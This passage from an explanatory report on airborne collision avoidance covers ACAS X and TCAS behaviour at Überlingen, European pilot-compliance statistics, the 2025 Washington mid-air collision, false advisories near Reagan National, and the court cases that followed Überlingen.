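An ACAS X unit in the Boeing would have penalized a further descent because the Tupolev was descending just below it. But ACAS X uses the same coordination as TCAS so that the two can work together. The unit with the higher address must follow the message from the unit with the lower address, and ACAS X enforces this by heavily penalizing any advisory that conflicts with that message. If only the Boeing had carried ACAS X, the Tupolev's older unit would still have sent the Boeing the instruction not to climb. Installing ACAS X in one aircraft may therefore not be enough to correct a poor advisory selected by TCAS in the other.

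### What tests of ACAS X have found

In a proposal to its member states, ICAO reported that ACAS Xa would reduce near mid-air collisions by about 20% compared with TCAS 7.1 and produce fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* records that its Council adopted the ACAS X standards on 7 March 2022, to apply from 3 November that year.

The expected fall in reversals is encouraging if the avoided ones were unnecessary, since a crew has only seconds to undo a manoeuvre after each reversal. But the Boeing's crew needed a reversal and did not get one, and a lower total does not show whether ACAS Xa issues necessary reversals sooner. The 20% reduction does not show this either, because it does not separate encounters in which one crew disobeys from the rest.

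Mathematical proof can cover cases that random simulation misses. Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft kept a constant horizontal and vertical speed, so they did not cover a crew who started to descend on a controller's order. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre. Such a proof can show that an advisory is safe against a given range of manoeuvres, provided the crew who receive it fly it as the model assumes.

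Simulation results also depend on how pilots are assumed to respond. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes two pilot models that European researchers used to test ACAS Xa. The "standard" pilot responds as the system expects, and the "typical" pilot responds in the wider range of ways seen in real flights. Results for the typical pilot are more informative about an encounter like Überlingen, where one crew flew against its advisory and the other responded gently.

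### The evidence still needed

The most useful evidence about the accident itself may already exist, but Chabert wrote in 2004 that EUROCONTROL's detailed findings on how TCAS behaved at Überlingen remained confidential. Publishing the simulation with CP112 would show when the reversal would have come and how large the gap would have been.

A replay of the recorded paths could then compare version 7.1 with ACAS Xa, first with the same software in both aircraft and then with old software in one of them. It should repeat each test with the two aircraft's addresses exchanged, and with a Boeing captain who pulls up at 0.1 g as well as one who responds as the designers expected.

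Radar records can show whether the newer software helps in service. Chabert's team asked aviation authorities to find and count encounters in which one crew flew against an advisory. Sorting enough of these encounters by software version would show how often the software issued a reversal and whether the other crew had time to follow it.

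## Do pilots follow advisories now that they must?

Most crews now move in the direction TCAS commands, but many respond too gently and some do not respond at all. In the largest recent European study, 38% or 55% of responses, depending on the scoring method, met the standard when measured eight seconds after the advisory. The share of crews moving in the opposite direction, as the Tupolev's crew did, was 34% or 1%. The gap comes mostly from how the two methods count crews who are slow to stop a climb or descent.

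### A year of European advisories

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of advisory messages that transponders sent to ground radar in the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The two EUROCONTROL researchers examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, because a shorter one may end before a pilot can respond.

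There are two ways to score a response in IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance written jointly with the airlines' trade association:

- **Method A** looks only at the vertical speed at a fixed moment, such as eight seconds after the advisory. The crew pass if they are no more than 300 feet a minute short of the required range and no more than 200 beyond it. An aircraft still moving the wrong way counts as "opposite".
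- **Method B** also considers how the aircraft was moving when the advisory came, and allows for the five-second delay and quarter-g acceleration that ICAO expects. A response counts as "opposite" only if the crew changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

Method A can count a crew as not following an advisory even when they respond correctly. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS commands a climb at the same rate, it needs more than ten seconds to come within the margin, even if the pilot responds exactly as ICAO expects.

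The table combines Michalski and Drozdowski's results for 270 "climb" and "descend" advisories and 759 "level off" advisories, which tell a crew to stop climbing or descending.

| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend, Method A | Climb or descend, Method B | Level off, Method A | Level off, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 24% | 31% | 43% | 63% |
| Too weak | 61%, including no response | 39% | 11%, including no response | 28% |
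| No response | Not separate | 23% | Not separate | 4% |
| Opposite | 12% | 3% | 42% | Under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

Method A classed 348 responses as opposite, 315 of them to "level off" advisories. Most of these crews were late to stop climbing or descending. Among climbing aircraft told to level off, the "opposite" share fell from 42% after eight seconds to 14% after sixteen. In 2020, before Method B existed, the pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, publicised the overall figure of 34% and said these crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. That greatly overstates how many pilots did what the Tupolev's crew did.

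Method B has the opposite weakness. If a crew is already descending when TCAS says "climb" and keeps descending, the method counts this as no response, though the aircraft is still going the wrong way. The BFU wanted ICAO to explicitly forbid crews from doing this. In the European data, 81 crews were moving in the opposite direction when TCAS told them to climb or descend. After eight seconds, 12 of them had made no measurable change or were going the wrong way faster.

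A "too weak" response is not always a serious failure. Seven seconds after his advisory, the Boeing's captain at Überlingen was descending at only about 400 feet a minute. Both methods would probably have rated his response as too weak at eight seconds, but the BFU found that he had responded correctly.

The crews who did nothing are more worrying. Eight seconds after a "climb" or "descend" advisory, 63 crews had not responded. The advisory ended within the next four seconds for 22 of them. Of the other 41, 36 had still not responded by then, four were moving the wrong way and only one had begun to comply. Many of these pilots had probably decided not to respond, or had not understood that they needed to, because more of them should have started in those four seconds if they were just slow.

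The radar data were processed every four seconds, so the researchers could not time an advisory exactly, and tracking software smooths the recorded vertical speeds. The aircraft's own recorders would be more accurate, but airlines generally do not share those data.

### Earlier measurements

In an earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action after a first warning and 36% after a follow-up warning, according to Fortune (2015). These failure rates are much lower than Method A's, but the magazine does not explain what counted as correct.

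*TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace* (Olson and Olszta, 2010) describes an FAA monitoring programme that automatically records advisories and matches them with radar tracks. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites one analysis of US radar data that put compliance at 41% for "climb" advisories and 59% for "descend" advisories, and a European estimate of 59% for the two together.

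The studies that put European compliance at 59% and later at 31% scored responses differently, so they don't show that compliance fell. The definition of compliance can greatly change the result. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time that an advisory was active, but complied fully in only 68% of the runs. No published series uses one definition for the years before and after November 2003, so the effect of ICAO's rule on pilots' behaviour is unknown.

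### Why crews do not comply

Michalski and Drozdowski's figures can be used to test some of the usual explanations for pilots' responses, although their study did not examine pilots' reasons and radar does not record what a controller was saying at the time.

Above FL 290, crews correctly followed only 4 of 28 "climb" advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore reject the common view that pilots disregard advisories mainly at low altitude, where they can more easily see the other aircraft. But their figures for opposite responses give that view some support. Under Method A, 30% of responses to "climb" advisories were opposite below FL 100, compared with 9% above it. Many of the low aircraft may have been descending to land, which would also raise the lower-altitude figure.

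Many in the industry believe that pilots who get an advisory to level off keep climbing or descending until they reach the level the controller cleared them to, and the late responses fit this. Crews who do this put the clearance ahead of the advisory for a few seconds, usually without harm because the controller's plan was sound. This is a milder and more common form of the choice the Tupolev's instructor made when he followed the controller instead of the advisory.

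In TCAS version 7.0, "adjust vertical speed, adjust" was an instruction to reduce the rate of climb or descent, but crews often increased it by mistake. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that this problem and the reversal flaw could together cause one collision every three years in European airspace. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* tested the corrections, including the new wording "level off, level off", in more than eight million simulated encounters. Among the 759 "level off" advisories in the later European data, Method B found only one crew that changed vertical speed in the wrong direction. This suggests that the clearer command worked, although there is no matching figure for the old wording.

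TCAS issues many unnecessary advisories in crowded airspace, and Katz and colleagues warn that these can reduce pilots' trust in it. Some US and international organisations wanted fewer of them, so *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined advisories issued to aircraft with a normal vertical gap of 500 or 1,000 feet. Distrust is a plausible reason for ignoring an advisory, but none of the compliance figures measure it.

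*TCAS RA Survey* reports the results of a pilot survey from EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017). Among pilots involved in an event where a crew did not follow an advisory, only about 5% had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. A complete lack of recent training therefore explains few of these events, but the training may not have covered the right situations. Only about 30% of the training included advisories to climb or descend through the other aircraft's level. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend introducing TCAS exercises without warning, because a pilot who expects an advisory does not have to overcome surprise.

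Airline crews did better than other crews. By Method B, 59% of their responses met the standard, compared with 40% for business aircraft. An aircraft's country of registration made little difference, so the results do not support the idea that only crews from some countries obey TCAS.

*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) was an early attempt to explain such behaviour mathematically. Its simulated pilots weighed the advisory against their instruments and what they could see. Each pilot considered a limited number of manoeuvres, estimated their outcomes, and chose the best. This required predicting the other pilot's move, which each pilot did by assuming that the other reasoned one step less deeply. In the model, compliance therefore depends partly on a guess about what the other crew will do. The Tupolev's instructor may never have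 made that guess if he did not know that advisories come in pairs.

### A crew who refused the controller

The Swiss Federal Aircraft Accident Board's *Schlussbericht Nr. 1789* describes an incident on 18 February 2002, four and a half months before Überlingen, in which another crew under Zurich's control received an order to descend and then a TCAS advisory to climb. The crew followed TCAS, almost two years before ICAO's new rule took effect.

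Crossair flight 3443, an Airbus A319 from Prague, was approaching Zurich ahead of a faster Hawker business jet that was level at FL 130. An approach controller cleared the Airbus to descend to FL 110, through the Hawker's level, then saw the mistake and twice told the crew to stop at FL 140. They did not answer. The captain was on the phone with the cabin crew and had switched off the controller's frequency on his headset.

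The controller turned the Hawker away, and its crew reported the Airbus in sight. When the Airbus crew reported traffic just below them, the controller told them to descend to FL 70. According to the captain, TCAS issued its warnings only after that instruction. The crew told the controller that they could not descend because they had an advisory to climb, and they climbed. At their closest, the aircraft were 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically.

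The captain told investigators that a fast descent would have been just as easy as a climb, and that the crew had followed the advisory because their procedures required it. Clear company procedures could therefore be enough to make a crew refuse a controller's instruction, even while ICAO's rules were vague.

But these pilots had an easier decision than the Tupolev's instructor. They knew that the other aircraft was just below them, so an order to descend was obviously dangerous. The instructor believed the Boeing was at his own level, so a descent seemed a reasonable way to avoid it. The Hawker also had no TCAS, so its crew could not have received a coordinated advisory. Like the instructor, the Boeing 767's crew in the later EUROCONTROL case followed a controller's instruction, which was to climb.

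### What partial compliance does to safety

According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduces the modelled risk of a collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and both crews respond, but by only about 8 if just one aircraft has it. IATA and EUROCONTROL put the overall reduction at a factor of only about 5, and say that pilots' responses are the most important single influence on how well TCAS performs.

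Chabert's European risk ratios for the improved reversal logic, 2.3% when both crews comply and 16.8% when one does not, allow a rough estimate of what the measured compliance rates mean. Suppose that each crew complies with probability p, independently of the other, and that TCAS gives no benefit if neither does. The overall ratio R is then:

R = p² × 2.3% + 2p(1 − p) × 16.8% + (1 − p)² × 100%

The result depends heavily on whether a weak or excessive response in the right direction counts as compliance. The figures below use Method B.

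| Advisories | R if any response in the right direction counts | R if only responses that met the standard count |
|---|---|---|
| All types assessed | 6% (p = 0.90) | 29% (p = 0.55) |
| Climb or descend only | 15% (p = 0.73) | 54% (p = 0.31) |

The true values should lie between the two columns, because a weak response still provides some of the intended gap. Even the lower estimates are well above the 2.3% that full compliance would give. The calculation leaves out the extra danger from crews who fly against an advisory. It also assumes that compliance is the same in every encounter. Londner and Moss warn that simulations that assume this can underestimate the collision risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond.

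Recorded encounters show the same pattern, though the sample is small. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at aircraft that passed within 1 nautical mile and 1,000 feet of each other after a single advisory. For "climb" and "descend" advisories, the average vertical gap was about 460 feet in the 7 cases where the crew followed the advisory, 280 feet in the 26 where they did not respond, and 100 feet in the 2 where they went the wrong way.

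Some crews never receive an advisory to follow. In a 14-day sample of airline flights, TCAS was out of service, switched off or missing on 1.4%. On another 0.6%, it spent at least five minutes above FL 100 in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The researchers believe most crews in this second group had selected the wrong mode.

### Is the rule or the training at fault?

The failures probably have different causes. Crews who move in the right direction but too gently appear to accept the rule and need practice. Training helped in Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Crews who do nothing for twelve seconds may instead believe they are entitled to ignore the advisory, perhaps because of the exceptions in the rule or the way airlines explain them.

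To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to match each advisory with the aircraft's flight data, the controller's radio recording and a confidential interview with the crew. It would be most useful to compare crews who received a contrary order with crews who did not. If compliance fell sharply only among those with a contrary order, pilots would still be putting the controller first, despite the rule. Researchers could then check whether the crews who obeyed the controller had ever practised such a conflict in a simulator, and what their manuals told them to do. The weak point would be training if crews who had practised were more likely to follow the advisory, but it would be the rule if trained crews still obeyed the controller and cited their own judgement or their manuals.

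Airlines already hold much of the flight data. IATA planned to add Method B indicators to its airline data exchange in 2025. But few airlines were contributing data when IATA reviewed TCAS events from April 2022 to March 2024, and its *SIRM Insights* lists low participation among the problems to solve.

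## Where the priority of the advisory stops

An advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, but a crew may disregard it when another cockpit warning takes priority or when following it would endanger the aircraft. At low heights, TCAS gives pilots no instruction to follow, only traffic advisories that warn of nearby aircraft. A regional airliner and an army helicopter were at such a height when they collided beside Washington's Reagan National airport on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard. The main source on that accident is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

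### Warnings that outrank an advisory

Three cockpit warnings rank above an advisory: the stall warning, the terrain warning ("pull up") and the warning of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. The FAA gives this ranking for both TCAS and ACAS Xa.

These dangers, such as hitting terrain or stalling, are usually more certain than a collision with another aircraft, because an advisory rests on a projection and the other crew may still move out of the way. A crew close to a stall may also be unable to fly the climb that TCAS commands.

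When one of these warnings sounds, TCAS switches to traffic advisories only. Any active resolution advisory disappears without the usual "clear of conflict" call. The FAA warns that its disappearance does not mean the aircraft are safely apart.

### Danger to the aircraft and traffic in sight

ICAO and the European Union let a crew disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. The FAA also makes an exception when the crew definitely has the traffic in sight.

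The evidence favours the stricter version. The captain of the 747 near Yaizu could see the DC-10 and still dived through its level. The NTSB thinks the instructor pilot of the helicopter near Washington probably answered the controller's report of traffic before he had found the airliner, a habit among crews who flew there often. The board also cites research showing that in daylight, with two aircraft closing at 120 knots, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before the collision. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing almost six times as fast.

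ACAS Xo, an optional addition to ACAS Xa, offers a more careful way to use a pilot's eyesight. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, a crew who have seen a neighbouring aircraft within 6 nautical miles can designate it. The system then suppresses alerts about that aircraft but keeps full protection against all others. Because the crew decide before an advisory sounds, they have more time to check that they have identified the right aircraft.

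### Traffic advisories, turns and "clear of conflict"

A traffic advisory does not permit a crew to manoeuvre. TCAS cannot measure another aircraft's bearing precisely enough to work out that aircraft's heading, so most displays show a symbol that does not indicate direction. Sometimes TCAS has no bearing at all, and the crew see only a line of text with the distance and relative height. TCAS units do not coordinate traffic advisories with each other, so two crews who acted on them could turn towards each other.

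Resolution advisories concern only vertical movement. They override a controller's order to climb, descend or stay level, but an order to turn does not contradict them, and a crew can usually turn while following the advisory. According to the FAA, horizontal advisories will not be available until a later system, ACAS III.

The advisory's priority normally ends when TCAS announces "clear of conflict". It does this once the aircraft have begun to move apart, or earlier if it calculates that they will pass at a safe distance. Before then, it may change "climb" to "level off". The crew must then stay level, even if the controller has cleared them to another altitude, until they hear "clear of conflict" or receive a new advisory.

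### Aircraft that TCAS cannot detect

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If the transponder works but does not report height, TCAS can issue only a traffic advisory, and above 15,500 feet it does not display the aircraft.

ACAS Xa narrows this gap slightly. It can optionally issue a traffic advisory about an aircraft that has no working transponder but broadcasts its position by ADS-B, a system based on satellite navigation. It still cannot issue a resolution advisory against that aircraft.

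### Why TCAS stops issuing advisories near the ground

TCAS also withdraws its warnings in stages as an aircraft nears the ground. The NTSB gives these nominal limits, each with a tolerance of 100 feet:

| Height above the ground | What TCAS no longer issues below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 feet | "Increase descent" |
| 1,100 feet | "Descend" |
| 1,000 feet | Any resolution advisory |
| 500 feet | Any spoken warning, including "traffic, traffic" |

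Resolution advisories stop at 900 feet for a descending aircraft and begin at 1,100 feet for a climbing one. The limits on descent advisories are there to avoid directing an aircraft into the ground. Wagner (2026) told the safety board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the limit on all advisories is a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts.

When engineers chose that limit, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these advisories easier to prevent. The NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits to take advantage of this.

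### The Washington collision

PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 jet with 64 people aboard, was turning to land on a clear, windy night. The helicopter, an army Black Hawk with a crew of three, was following a published route down the Potomac River, below the airliners' approach paths. One controller was speaking to both crews, but on separate frequencies, so neither could hear the other's replies.

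About 20 seconds before the collision, TCAS called "traffic, traffic" in the airliner. No resolution advisory followed, because the airliner was already below 900 feet. The helicopter carried no TCAS. About three seconds after the traffic call, the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind". The helicopter's altimeters had probably also misled its crew. According to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the pilots' union ALPA, they probably read about 100 feet too low.

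As at Überlingen, one controller was covering two jobs and a crucial radio message did not get through. But the airliner's crew received neither an advisory nor an instruction to avoid the helicopter, so a rule that ranks advisories above instructions could not have helped them.

The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and height limits. It thinks the crew would probably have followed an advisory, since their airline trained pilots to do so even against a controller's instruction. It says only that the manoeuvre "may have prevented the collision". The assumption that the crew would have complied is reasonable, but the European compliance figures show that a trained crew may still respond too weakly.

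The traffic advisory gave the crew little help. To find the helicopter, they would have had to look down at the display and then search outside while turning and slowing for a short runway. The board doubts that they made a focused search, and recorder data suggest that they saw the helicopter only about one second before impact.

Investigators repeated the approach in a simulator with two other PSA crews and gave them the same warning. One captain began looking for traffic, then found the aircraft too high and abandoned the landing. He and his first officer rated the workload intolerable, even though the simulator was calmer than the real night.

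Pilots may also misread the lack of a resolution advisory. Of five PSA pilots the investigators questioned, only one knew the height below which TCAS stops issuing these advisories. A pilot who does not know it could hear "traffic, traffic", wait for a command that TCAS will not give, and take the silence as reassurance.

### Would lower limits have helped?

The NTSB used simulations based on the accident to test several changes to the equipment:

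| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS issues advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near mid-air collision falls by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa replaces TCAS, with the present limits | Traffic advisory comes about 8 seconds earlier, but still no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa issues advisories down to 300 feet | Risk falls by more than 90% |
| The helicopter carries ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft, and the airliner's TCAS is unchanged | Risk falls by more than 50% |

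Better software alone would therefore not have given the airliner's crew a command. The reductions also depend on crews flying the advisories, and they come from variations on a single encounter. They do not show how many unnecessary advisories the lower limits would cause on ordinary approaches.

Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near Reagan National came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Over a partly overlapping period, TCAS issued only about 15 advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport. In many of the other encounters, the helicopter's crew may have been keeping clear by eye, which TCAS does not take into account. Lower limits could cause some of these encounters to end in abandoned landings, each of which sends an airliner back into crowded airspace.

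The safety board allowed for this in its recommendations. In a letter of February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue advisories at lower heights, and to require the change only if the answer was yes. It also asked the FAA to:

- require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS;
- require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, once its standard is published;
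- make spoken traffic advisories include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending;
- require traffic displays to show which way other aircraft are heading;
- require aircraft that must broadcast their position by ADS-B to receive other aircraft's broadcasts too, with an audible alert.

Receiving those broadcasts could have given the airliner's crew much more warning. In the board's simulation, a system using them warned the crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, and told them where to look. The NTSB believes that better information could have let the crew act sooner. That could conflict with the ban on manoeuvring because of a traffic advisory alone, unless "acting" means finding the helicopter, questioning the controller or abandoning the landing. Crews would need to know which of these they may do in response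 to the better display.

The early changes mostly concerned airspace rather than TCAS. Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that the FAA permanently closed the helicopter corridor. In December 2025, the US Senate passed the ROTOR Act, a bill on receiving ADS-B broadcasts, according to ALPA.

ACAS Xa was not in service on any aircraft when the safety board reported in January 2026, although its technical standard dated from 2018. Boeing and Airbus had been unwilling to install a system that Europe did not accept. Europe accepted it in March 2025, but no regulation required airlines to switch. The standard for the helicopter version was still a draft.

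### False advisories

In early March 2025, a month after the collision, crews near the same airport received a series of false advisories. A letter to two cabinet secretaries from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) lists ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings, affecting airliners and Coast Guard aircraft. The letter cites an FAA briefing that traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment the Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. According to the FAA, the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed limits and without giving notice.

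Senator Ted Cruz also blamed the navy. He says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* that the two agencies had been testing the equipment improperly, despite an earlier FAA warning about interference. FlightGlobal reported that Cruz asked the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, whether this was accurate, and Rocheleau replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct."

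The Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the Washington area on 1 March, according to AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The FAA's briefing described an activation, which may not have been a test, so both statements could be literally true. The FAA's finding that counter-drone equipment caused the alerts is well supported, but who was using it and why remained in dispute.

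Deliberate interference could also cause false advisories. On 21 January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) listed a notice about weaknesses in TCAS II. According to the security company Shift5, the notice covers version 7.1 and earlier, the researchers reported no sign that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, and doing so would require very specific conditions.

A false advisory may continue to affect pilots after it ends. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator study in which 30 pilots faced interference with TCAS and other safety systems. The pilots made avoiding manoeuvres, abandoned landings and diverted to other airports, and they came to distrust the affected systems. Crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to limit it to traffic advisories or switch it to standby,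 so they would have received no command if a real threat had appeared.

A crew who receive a single unexpected advisory should still follow it, because they cannot check it in time. Let q be the probability that it is false, t the added collision risk from ignoring a true advisory, and f the added risk from obeying a false one. Obeying is safer when:

(1 − q) × t > q × f

If half of all advisories were false, obeying would be safer whenever t was greater than f. If nine in ten were false, t would have to be more than nine times f. At cruising height f is small because the aircraft's height changes so little, but it is larger near a busy airport, where an unnecessary climb may lead towards other traffic. Repeated false advisories in one place are therefore a reason for the authorities to find the source quickly and warn crews, before pilots begin deciding for themselves which advisories to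 believe.

### Three orders at once

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 4,000 feet, 1,900 feet above hills that rise ahead of it. Another aircraft with TCAS is approaching from slightly above. At this height above the ground, TCAS issues an advisory about 15 seconds before the aircraft are closest, compared with 35 seconds in the cruise.

| Time | Order or event | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
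| 0 seconds | Controller: "maintain 4,000 feet" | Stay level |
| 2 seconds | TCAS: "descend, descend" | Start descending within five seconds, and tell the controller when they can |
| 12 seconds | Terrain warning: "pull up" | Climb immediately |
| 17 seconds | The two aircraft are closest | Keep climbing until clear of the ground |
| Afterwards | Terrain warning stops | Follow any new advisory; otherwise return to the controller's level and report |

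The crew are right to disobey the controller at first and TCAS later. When the terrain warning sounds, the "descend" advisory disappears, so they no longer have opposite commands from two machines. But they are now climbing towards the other aircraft and have not heard "clear of conflict".

The other crew still have some protection. Their TCAS can issue resolution advisories against an aircraft whose unit issues only traffic advisories, although the two units no longer coordinate. If the other crew received "climb" at the same moment and responded as the designers expect, they will be about 210 feet higher when the two aircraft are closest.

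A crew who already knew about the rising ground could have refused to descend, because descending would have endangered the aircraft. They should then have stayed level, since climbing without a terrain warning would have opposed the advisory.

### Do the limits weaken the case for priority?

Most of these limits define the rule's scope more than they weaken it. The advisory takes priority because TCAS has fresher data than the controller and coordinates both aircraft. Those advantages do not help a crew avoid terrain, and they are absent when TCAS cannot detect the other aircraft or issues no advisory. In those cases, the controller's instruction stands because no higher-priority instruction contradicts it.

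The American exception for traffic in sight weakens the rule because it lets a pilot's judgement replace the advisory on how to avoid that aircraft, which is the problem TCAS is designed to solve. To test the exception, investigators could collect cases in which crews declined an advisory because they could see the traffic, and check against radar whether they were watching the right aircraft and how closely they passed it. If crews were often watching the wrong aircraft, the FAA should adopt ICAO's stricter wording.

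The height limits determine when a crew can receive an advisory at all. The FAA could replay several years of radar data from busy airports with the limit lowered to 300 feet. It would need to count the additional dangerous encounters that would have triggered an advisory, the safe landings that crews would have abandoned, and any new conflicts caused when those crews climbed away. Comparing how crews near Reagan National responded to advisories before and after March 2025 could show whether ten false advisories made pilots slower to follow real ones.

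## Who was held responsible in court

No court tried the people who gave or received the conflicting orders over Überlingen. Both crews died in the collision, and the controller, Peter Nielsen, was still under investigation when a bereaved father killed him in February 2004. The courts dealt with Skyguide's staff, the German state and the makers of TCAS. In Japan, the two controllers from the near-collision off Yaizu did stand trial, and the judges had to decide whether a controller is to blame when a crew flies against its TCAS advisory.

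### The criminal trial at Bülach

On 7 August 2006 Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter and negligent disruption of public transport. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) identifies them as three air traffic control managers, the project leader for that night's maintenance, another maintenance worker, a technical system manager, a supervisor, and the controller who was on a break. The trial opened on 15 May 2007 at the district court in Bülach, near Zurich. All eight denied the charges. The prosecutors asked for suspended prison sentences of 6 to 15 months.

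On 4 September 2007 the court convicted the three managers and the project leader and acquitted the other four. The managers received one-year prison sentences, suspended for two years. The project leader received a suspended fine of 13,500 Swiss francs. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) also reports a 90-day jail sentence for him, which is probably a misunderstanding, because Swiss courts set such fines in daily units and 90 units of 150 francs make 13,500. Nobody appealed.

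The court blamed the managers for tolerating nights with a single controller. According to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007), the court found that two controllers on duty could have avoided the collision, and that the managers knew the repairs would make the work harder. The presiding judge, Rainer Hohler, said that staffing the whole centre with one controller at night "goes completely against air traffic security principles". The Independent reported that the judges believed the four convicted employees had contributed to a "climate of negligence".

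Some defendants blamed Nielsen for not following procedures. The prosecutors replied that he was not solely at fault and pointed to a lack of risk awareness across the company.

One ground for the acquittals was that working alone in light traffic was common practice at the time. This can be reconciled with the managers' convictions, because a controller who takes his break under an arrangement his superiors accept is doing what his employer expects, while his superiors could have ended it. The court also found no proof of the allegation that Nielsen had lacked the information he needed to do his job.

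The prosecutors had not charged the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that he was unaware of the conditions in Zurich and had no "direct responsibility". This reasoning is awkward because it makes a chief executive safer from prosecution the less he knows about how his company works at night. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reported that Francis Schubert, who led Skyguide during the trial, had admitted in May that its system "didn't function as it was supposed to" on the night of the collision. After the verdict, he attributed the accident mainly to systemic causes.

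### Germany's liability for airspace run from Zurich

The Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines, sued the German state for 2.6 million euros at the regional court in Konstanz. Germany argued that the Swiss controllers should be liable, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Ordered To Pay Russian Airline For 2002 Collision* (2006). On 27 July 2006 the court ruled for the airline and postponed the decision on the sum.

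The court reasoned that the German constitution made air traffic control a task of the federal state. Germany had let Skyguide control the airspace around Lake Constance, but in the court's view it had never "effectively transferred" the task to Switzerland. Germany therefore remained responsible for the task and liable if it was carried out badly. According to Business Recorder, the court concluded that Germany could not pass this liability on to Skyguide.

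The court also considered what caused the crash. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) quotes the court's view that the failures had overloaded the only controller at work. The chief judge, Wilhelm Müller, thought a working conflict alert and telephone could have prevented the crash. But Germany lost because it was responsible for air traffic control, regardless of how anyone in Zurich or in the cockpits had behaved.

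Germany appealed the first-instance ruling, but the two sides settled in late 2013, before a higher court had decided the constitutional question.

By then Germany had changed Article 87d of its constitution, which since 2009 has allowed foreign air navigation organisations authorised under European law to carry out air traffic control in Germany. The Swiss federal government's draft law of June 2008, the *Bundesgesetz über die Luftfahrt* (2008), proposed letting the government conclude air navigation agreements that include terms on liability for damage. Such terms matter because a valid delegation does not by itself settle which country pays.

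### Claims against Skyguide, the airline and the makers of TCAS

Skyguide settled with many families out of court in 2003 and 2004. Swissinfo's *Skyguide starts to pay crash victim families* (2003) reported the first agreement, with the families of twelve victims. Expatica (2003), citing a German newspaper, put the payments at 100,000 to 300,000 US dollars each, depending on income and the number of dependants. Expatica also described the twelve victims as aircrew, which cannot be right because the two aircraft carried only eleven crew.

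Families of the dead children received much less, roughly 30,000 to 36,000 francs, probably because the calculation was based on income and dependants, which children don't have. Some relatives went to court for more, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected their appeals in 2011.

Two larger claims were pending at Konstanz in 2006. DHL and 19 insurance companies wanted 36 million euros from Germany. Skyguide's insurer, Winterthur, wanted 2.5 million euros from Bashkirian Airlines, presumably because the Tupolev's crew had contributed to the collision. By the time that case opened in March 2008, the airline had filed for bankruptcy under Russian law.

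Relatives of some of the victims also sued the American makers of TCAS, Honeywell and its partner company ACSS, in Barcelona, the Tupolev's destination. They alleged that the reversal logic was defective and that the guidance was unclear about whether pilots should follow the advisory or the controller. Barcelona's provincial court held both companies liable in 2012, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld their liability in January 2015.

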